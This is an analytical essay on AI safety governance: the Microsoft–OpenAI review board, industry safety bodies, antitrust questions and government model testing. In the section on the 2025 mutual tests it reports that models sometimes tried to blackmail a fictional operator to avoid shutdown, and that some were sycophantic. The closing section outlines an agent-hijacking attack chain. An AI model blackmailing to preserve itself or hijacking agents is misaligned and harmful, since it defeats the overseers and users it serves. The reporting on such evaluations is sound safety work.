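In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, in a new version of its Bing search engine, before the model had safety approval. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a report by a former OpenAI employee and questions from the press, according to an August 2024 letter from Warren and Trahan. An Indian news report, Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, places the admission after a New Yorker investigation of April 2026. That must be wrong, because the 2024 letter already described the admission.

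For that investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The documents included memos by two former OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which the reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The investigation's most important new claim about India was that Microsoft had gone ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice.

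If OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft deliberately overrode its wishes. But the claim is hard to interpret because, according to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft also kept the test from OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if OpenAI objected to a proposal without learning that Microsoft had acted on it. An objection by OpenAI's senior representatives on the joint board would be much stronger evidence that Microsoft ignored its partner's formal rights.

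The accounts of how OpenAI's directors found out about the test are also allegations. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, reportedly heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, likewise reports that an independent director learned of it from an employee after a meeting that Altman attended. The two accounts agree but may well come from the same few people, and neither establishes when Altman learned about the test.

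The most serious allegation about the joint board is that it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely after the board learned of the India test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this allegation to the New York Times in 2024. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Neither account shows what board members said to one another in private.

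Microsoft could argue that a small trial didn't count as a deployment. It said in 2023 that the board's rules covered a model's first release and its later uses, and showing a model's answers to members of the public seems to be one or the other. But Microsoft gave that description a year after the test, and the thresholds that applied in 2022 aren't public. It could perhaps also argue that its staff misread an untested procedure, although this wouldn't explain why it later denied having used GPT-4 at all.

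If the board's approval was binding, OpenAI lost control in this case, because Microsoft ignored the requirement. This was partly because OpenAI couldn't cut off access to models that ran on Microsoft's computers. Its main sanctions were to complain, sue or end the relationship, and ending the relationship would have left it without the means to train its next model. Early in 2023 it accepted the further $10 billion and renewed Azure's exclusivity. OpenAI may have cared little about a small test, or cared a good deal but had no alternative to Microsoft.

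### Later disputes over releases

OpenAI and Microsoft also disagreed about the new Bing's main launch in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which also relied on the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft launched it anyway, and within days users were publishing hostile and bizarre replies from the chatbot. In its defence, Microsoft says it tested the model extensively with OpenAI, began with a limited preview, and capped the length of conversations to stop them drifting.

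This episode is weaker evidence of lost control than the India test. Microsoft counts GPT-4 among the models the joint board reviewed, and a partner can warn about a product and still vote to approve it. Without the board's minutes, outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI's representatives tried to block the launch.

In another dispute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly tried to avoid the board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip safety-board review, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026). Windows Central identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and the body as the joint board, and reports that OpenAI's lead counsel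 contradicted Altman's claim.

Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because she could have been prosecuted for lying. But it concerns what Altman told her and doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. Musk's lawyers claimed that it was. Assuming this was true, David Schizer, their expert on non-profit governance, said that no board should accept such conduct, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict is weak evidence about the joint board.

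The GPT-4 Turbo dispute is hard to explain by Microsoft's greater wealth alone. If the allegations are true, leaders of both companies were willing to bypass the board. Both companies earned money from new models, and no member of the public or government had any known role in the review. A joint board can fail because neither partner much wants it to succeed, as well as because it cannot restrain the stronger one.

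### What leaving would have cost

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Altman, and the crisis that followed showed what each company could do without the other. The directors accused him of not being consistently candid with them. Toner later explained more specifically that he had misinformed them on several occasions about the company's formal safety processes, according to Fortune (2024). Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that an outside law firm had found that product safety concerns didn't cause the dismissal.

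Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did, offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Meyer (2023) judged in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Microsoft had come out of the crisis very well.

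Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the people, computers, data and legal rights to carry on. "We are below them, above them, around them," he said. Microsoft could make a credible offer to hire OpenAI's staff within a weekend, although a mass move would have been expensive and slow, and Microsoft preferred to see Altman return to OpenAI.

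OpenAI had nothing comparable. Its directors had the formal power to choose the chief executive and used it, but employees forced them to reverse their decision with a threat that only Microsoft's money made realistic. The employees had their own reasons, though, including a planned sale of their shares. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board of directors and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

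OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft also reflected its own ambitions. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, agreed at the Musk trial that the company needed enormous computing power for its commercial products, but said it did not necessarily need that power for its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. A laboratory content with smaller-scale safety research could have left Microsoft far more easily, but it would have had no frontier models to submit to a review board.

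### How the terms changed

OpenAI's alternatives to Microsoft improved rapidly after 2023. In 2024 it agreed to use Oracle's data centres, with Microsoft's cooperation. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The same day, Microsoft disclosed that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, which let it choose to supply that capacity before OpenAI could go to anyone else.

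OpenAI then faced a harder negotiation. It needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company in which investors could hold ordinary shares, and SoftBank could withhold billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't finish the restructuring by the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that, to put pressure on Microsoft, OpenAI executives had discussed publicly accusing it of anti-competitive behaviour. In Nash's bargaining model, such an accusation would have weakened Microsoft's fallback without improving OpenAI's.

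The companies settled in October 2025. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the restructured company, a stake then worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on compute and gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

The two companies amended their agreement again in April 2026. By then Amazon had promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and the Financial Times had reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over a related cloud deal that might have broken its remaining exclusive rights. The amendment let OpenAI sell all its products, including the API that other companies use to build its models into their software, through any cloud provider.

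| Terms from | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where it could sell | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | Microsoft, unless Microsoft agreed to an exception | API through OpenAI and Azure | OpenAI's directors decide when it has arrived, and Microsoft has no licence to it |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined the work | API still exclusive to Azure | No change |
| October 2025 | Any supplier | API exclusive to Azure until AGI, most other products on any cloud | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's claim, and Microsoft keeps rights to models through 2032 in any case |
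| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on it |

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

The AGI clause was OpenAI's most valuable formal right against Microsoft, at least on paper, but it was awkward to use. OpenAI's public definition of AGI leaves plenty of room to dispute which work is economically valuable and what counts as outperforming a human. Microsoft would almost certainly have fought a declaration of AGI in court while continuing to run the computers that OpenAI needed.

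The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which required a system capable of generating the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than superiority over humans, but the test has little to do with safety, since a dangerous system with no profitable use would fail it.

Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The announcement did not name the experts or describe how they would be chosen, though the selection method would largely determine whom the panel favoured. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any developed after AGI, subject to what the companies called appropriate safety guardrails. It would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods only until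 the panel confirmed AGI or 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI lost control by giving up the right to make the decision alone. In April 2026 the question lost most of its remaining financial importance, as each company exchanged a large, uncertain claim for a smaller, more predictable one. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of technical progress. Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

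### What OpenAI gained

OpenAI clearly gained commercial control rights as its alternatives grew. It won the right to buy compute elsewhere in the same week that it announced other suppliers, and it could sell through any cloud soon after Amazon became a major investor. This fits the prediction that a partner gets better terms once it has a realistic alternative. Microsoft may also have granted some of these rights because it was happy for others to bear the cost and risk of OpenAI's expansion. Analysts reported in early 2025 that Microsoft was cancelling some data-centre leases.

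In exchange for these rights, OpenAI gave up shares and its sole say over AGI, and made the Azure commitment. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, testified that in both the 2023 and 2025 transactions the non-profit had given up a great deal without properly assessing what it received in return. According to Piedmont Exedra, a lawyer for Microsoft answered that the non-profit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, but that value doesn't show that the non-profit got a fair price for the powers it gave away.

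The announced terms don't give OpenAI a stronger right to stop Microsoft from releasing a product on safety grounds. The promise of guardrails on models after AGI comes closest, but the companies didn't explain who would set or enforce them. OpenAI could now more easily withstand a falling-out with Microsoft, so Microsoft might listen to a warning it would have ignored in 2022. This is plausible, but the public record contains no later dispute that would test it.

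### What became of the board

OpenAI's letter of July 2024 is the last clear sign that the board was active. The companies do not appear to have announced its closure, its membership or the date of its last review since then, so it is not publicly known whether the board still operates.

OpenAI meanwhile developed its own safety review system. Under a framework it published in December 2023, its executives decide whether a model is safe to release and its directors can reverse their decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September 2024 that a committee of directors was taking over oversight of major releases and could delay them. OpenAI (2025) described how it scores each model's risks before and after adding safeguards.

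The committee kept its role through the restructuring. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, whose consent OpenAI needed, recorded that the committee could order safeguards and even halt a release. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it in 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called. Microsoft has no announced seat on the committee. The arrangement gives OpenAI's directors clearer authority over OpenAI's own launches than the joint board publicly gave them, but it would not have stopped Microsoft's test in India, because Microsoft was the company offering the model to users there.

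## Shared safety bodies among rival AI companies

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed models together because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and both companies sold the resulting models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly competitors, although Anthropic also rents computers from Google, and they have other reasons to cooperate on safety. A competitor's researchers may notice dangers that a model's own developers have missed, and a company that delays a model for safety reasons loses fewer customers if its rivals delay theirs too.

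OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A larger group of companies runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association with a small research fund. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a more ambitious body, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write rules for testing and auditing models. These companies are unequal, but the gap between them and other developers is much larger. Smaller developers may have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

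### The 2025 mutual tests

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic's researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI's researchers tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market. The testers used the companies' developer APIs, and each company relaxed some filters around its own models that would have interrupted the tests.

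In OpenAI's tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, which limited false answers but made the models less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models followed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

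Anthropic concluded that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about making drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, agreeing with users when it shouldn't have. When given a strong incentive and an easy opportunity, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down. The tests were artificial, and each team knew its own models much better than its rival's, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

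Each company wrote up its own findings, and both published on 27 August 2025. Each could therefore embarrass the other, which probably encouraged both to be fair. But neither could affect a launch. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have tested only released models because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would draw scrutiny from competition regulators. They also had a commercial reason to keep their next models secret.

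Early that August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. It promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests.

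Anthropic had less money and compute than OpenAI, but it owned its model, so it could end OpenAI's access without anyone's permission. It also decided which uses counted as safety testing. OpenAI could have done the same to Anthropic, so the two had roughly equal control despite their different sizes. The arrangement also committed them to little, because neither had given the other anything it couldn't quickly take back. If either had left, it would have lost some useful criticism and perhaps faced a few days of bad press.

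### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must develop and deploy frontier models, show that it is committed to making them safe, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. Members pay dues, and their representatives make up its operating board.

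The Forum's public description doesn't make clear whether larger members pay more or have more votes. If those six members had one vote each, Anthropic would have as much voting power as Google, which is far richer. A developer that didn't qualify for membership would have no vote at all, even if its customers started to treat the Forum's guidance as the industry norm.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund, announced in October 2023, started with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. In 2026, Anthropic was spending about that much on computing every five hours. The fund pays outside researchers to study the risks of frontier models and ways to test for them. An independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, with an advisory committee that included outside experts, company staff and experienced grantmakers. The Forum took over running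 it in 2025, which brought the final choice of grants closer to the companies whose models the researchers study.

Smaller developers can read the research a shared safety body funds without helping to pay for it, as expected under Olson and Zeckhauser's model of shared goods. But they have little say over the topics. Academics can apply for grants, but whoever writes the call for proposals decides whether it covers, say, biological weapons or the business practices of large AI companies.

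The Forum also lets its members share information that they don't publish. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and worrying new capabilities. A small developer outside the Forum might not hear about a weakness that its own model shares. Members have a good reason to keep the group small, since a description of a weakness can help an attacker, but the secrecy also gives them an advantage over competitors.

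The Forum has no announced power to fine a member or stop a release. A member that left would lose the shared information and some goodwill but could keep selling its models, so membership commits a company to very little. Meta joined, yet by September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta held that each company should take responsibility for its own products.

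### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called for the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate staff and a lot of compute. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

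Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Information and the outlets that followed up its story describe only a plan, though at least one news aggregator has described the authority as already launched. Most of the details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

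The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison overstates the authority's strength, because FINRA has powers that the three companies can't create by agreement among themselves.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public | Undecided |
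| Who pays | Mainly its member firms | Undecided, though Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | None announced |
| Government's role | The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals | None at launch |

The authority's power over its founders would depend on whether their customers, insurers or government buyers required its certification. Without that requirement, a developer could leave and carry on as before, whereas a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop selling to the public.

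A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the most detail about what the authority would do. The authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and turn developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. It would also certify outside auditors, which could be its most important power, because a company that must choose from an approved list can't simply hire the most lenient firm it can find.

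The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had enough resources. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests but hadn't settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

The possible leaders include former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations. Sriram Krishnan, a candidate for chief executive, advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a general partner at the investment firm a16z, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Arati Prabhakar directed the White House science office under President Biden. The group also discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg for senior posts.

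The group considered Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who runs the testing non-profit METR, for scientific adviser. Christiano would bring expertise as an adviser to CAISI, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which connects him to a company the authority is supposed to judge. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. Some of the others hadn't formally heard from the companies, according to 李, and may no longer be under consideration.

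Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its founders could end up deciding when a competitor has to meet their rules. It is still undecided whether those competitors would get a vote first.

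The founders' influence would depend on the voting rule as well as on their contributions. Suppose the three companies paid dues and held votes in proportion to the compute they were using at the end of 2025. Nobody has proposed this particular scheme, but it would give OpenAI 39 percent of the votes, Google 35 percent and Anthropic 26 percent. Under simple majority rule, any two could outvote the third, so all three would have equal voting power. If decisions needed two thirds of the votes, OpenAI and Google could pass anything together, and Anthropic's votes could never change the outcome, even though it paid about a quarter of the dues.

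### Opposition to a government-backed body

The three companies first wanted to set up the authority with the government, and the White House drafted an executive order. The plan then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) instead reports that the order failed to win enough support within the administration.

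Both explanations could be true, since officials may have listened to Zuckerberg and Huang, but it is hard to tell how much difference they made. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes, and Huang was publicly arguing that predictions of catastrophe had no scientific basis, so he may have been telling the White House what it already believed. Congress was also making little progress before the November elections.

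The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government went further. This gave opponents more leverage, because Meta could make consensus difficult by refusing to join. Neither Meta nor Nvidia had a formal veto, but each could make the project harder for an administration that had little enthusiasm for regulation.

The three companies chose to go ahead alone, but a private body can't compel Meta to submit a model for testing. If the report about Zuckerberg and Huang is right, they helped remove the feature that would have given the authority power over Meta, though they didn't stop it from forming. The three founders also lost something, because the rules they wanted for all their competitors may now apply only to the founders.

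### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a few days after the report about the planned authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed an agreement with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement is voluntary and also provides for oversight by company boards.

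Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a government-backed standards body, but both their companies signed the Accord, which requires much less of them. Each company sets its own internal controls, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. No signatory has authority over another's models, and a company that breaks its promises faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The arrangement is close to Zuckerberg's view that companies should be responsible for their own products.

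The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA reported the deadlines that the White House announced afterwards:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
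| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

These dates let outsiders check whether a company has met the Accord's December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor. It will be harder to know whether the auditor is any good, because the announced terms don't specify what the auditor must have access to, whether it can publish, or what happens if it objects to a release. A company could meet every deadline with an auditor that sees only what the company chooses to show it.

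The planned standards authority could fill part of this gap by certifying auditors. If the White House or large customers expected signatories to use certified auditors, the authority, founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would help decide who could inspect Meta and xAI. Those two companies would have a strong reason to seek seats on it or to keep the two schemes separate.

### Do these bodies protect the largest companies?

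Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September 2026 of forming a cartel in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce American competition law, was also suspicious. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

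A safety standard could protect large companies without anyone intending it to. Suppose it requires a month of tests and an audit costing several million dollars. A company with thousands of engineers and billions in revenue would barely notice the expense, while a start-up might have to raise money to pay for it. If the standard also assumed that the developer controlled every copy of its model, a company that releases open models couldn't comply however much it spent. The people writing the rules would probably design them around their own models, which they know best.

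Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also worried that the exemption could strengthen the largest firms. Some of these critics have commercial interests. Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticised, and Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models.

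The large developers reply that they want to put the heaviest duties on themselves. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most start-ups would be well below both thresholds. The standards authority's first assessments would probably leave out many open-model developers, which would have a similar effect.

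Exempting smaller companies is a good answer to the complaint about costs. But Gomez's main complaint was about who writes the rules, and an exemption gives a company no influence over them. If the company grows enough to cross the threshold, it will have to follow rules that its established competitors wrote. Giving smaller developers and outside experts votes before the authority adopts its first standards would address this better. The authority doesn't exist yet and the companies haven't decided who its members will be, so the charge of entrenchment is still a prediction.

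The draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress would give the government only a narrow power to intervene. The Department of Commerce could block a model only if it could foresee the model soon causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Other federal agencies couldn't suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws. This would leave most decisions about release with the developer, though supporters could reasonably say that a narrow power is harder to misuse.

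Cohere has accepted safety commitments alongside its larger rivals. In November 2026 it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and six other companies, along with the governments of Canada, France and four other countries. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Signing fits Gomez's claim that he objects only to how the leading developers want to make the rules, not to having rules.

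### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act limits cooperation among these companies by forbidding agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies usually prefer the rule of reason because it lets them explain why they cooperated.

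Joint testing and warnings about security flaws carry fairly little antitrust risk. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a Mondaq article argues that sharing information about weaknesses in AI models could work in much the same way. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is riskier, because companies are supposed to compete on them.

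Felstead thinks the most useful form of cooperation could be a joint pause, in which developers agree that if any of them finds a dangerous capability, they will all stop training similar models until they have adequate safeguards. Such a pause is also the hardest arrangement to defend in court, because a judge could easily treat it as an agreement to restrict output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge some joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. But it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that are time-limited, open to review and demonstrably linked to a risk.

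Companies that agree to slow down would have other legal problems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets, export controls, directors' duties to shareholders and state AI laws among them.

A promise to pause is also most valuable to a company that fears its rival will break it. A developer that stops training first could fall months behind, and it may be unable to enforce the agreement in court if the agreement is illegal. This is a version of the commitment problem in Fearon's and Powell's models. It affects the developer with less money most, because a richer rival could more easily pull ahead by breaking its promise. A law requiring all developers to pause would avoid this problem, since the government could enforce it.

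In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI wanted federal safety requirements but didn't think the companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request is very different from a waiver for safety conversations, and a critic could oppose it without objecting to the waiver.

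Officials have been more willing to advise companies than to exempt them from antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer that wanted to discuss a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. A company can also ask the department to explain, in a business review letter, how it would view a specific proposal.

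Most of the competition experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One expert warned against letting agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence. Developers therefore can't rely on good intentions, although they could argue that a pause after a failed safety test differs from a permanent ban on competing over price.

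The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. They later opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the public comment period ended in late May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). The investment firm a16z, which backs many start-ups, argued in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that the uncertainty hurts small companies most because they can't afford a legal analysis of every partnership. It asked for clear safe harbours that take account of market power. If the agencies follow that advice, two small developers could find it easier to share safety work than OpenAI and Google would.

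Official guidance wouldn't settle the matter, because private parties can sue. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers filed a federal lawsuit in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They want to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would give customers less for their money. Their main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and the supportive replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, that asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

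The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, so they will have to show that the executives made an agreement. Several people publicly endorsing the same essay is weak evidence of one, since the companies could say that each leader was giving an opinion about policy. Plans for a joint standards authority may give the plaintiffs better evidence, particularly if private messages show the founders discussing when to release their models.

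A federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from an antitrust class action, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling didn't decide whether anyone had broken the law. Until a court decides that, the companies' lawyers will probably prefer promises that each company makes alone, such as Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These promises carry much less antitrust risk, but a company can withdraw its own without asking its rivals.

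## Government institutes and the companies whose models they test

Public institutes don't compete with the developers whose models they test, so they avoid many of the legal and commercial problems that rivals face when they cooperate. They also have government backing. But neither Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) nor its American counterpart, CAISI, can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so both depend on voluntary agreements.

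### How a test works

At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government pushed for pre-deployment testing, and several leading developers agreed to let governments test their new models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, now called CAISI, in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, but Meta isn't among them.

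An institute can ask to test a model, but the developer largely sets the timetable because only the developer knows what it is about to release and when. The developer also supplies the version the institute tests. Developers often give CAISI models with weakened safeguards or none at all, because a tester can't tell from a model's refusals alone whether it has a dangerous ability. Experts from other government agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified environments.

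The developer and the government both learn the results. CAISI describes any product improvements that follow as voluntary, and its announcement of the May agreements doesn't mention a right to delay a release or a rule about publication. Under the announced terms, the developer decides whether to delay a launch after a bad result.

The British institute is in much the same position. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers were pressing it to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a problem. The government answered that it expected developers to deal with any risks before launch, but it had no legal power to make them.

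An institute without a veto can still find security flaws in a company's product, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and attacked the released version in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Its team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an outsider's instructions, and succeeded about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

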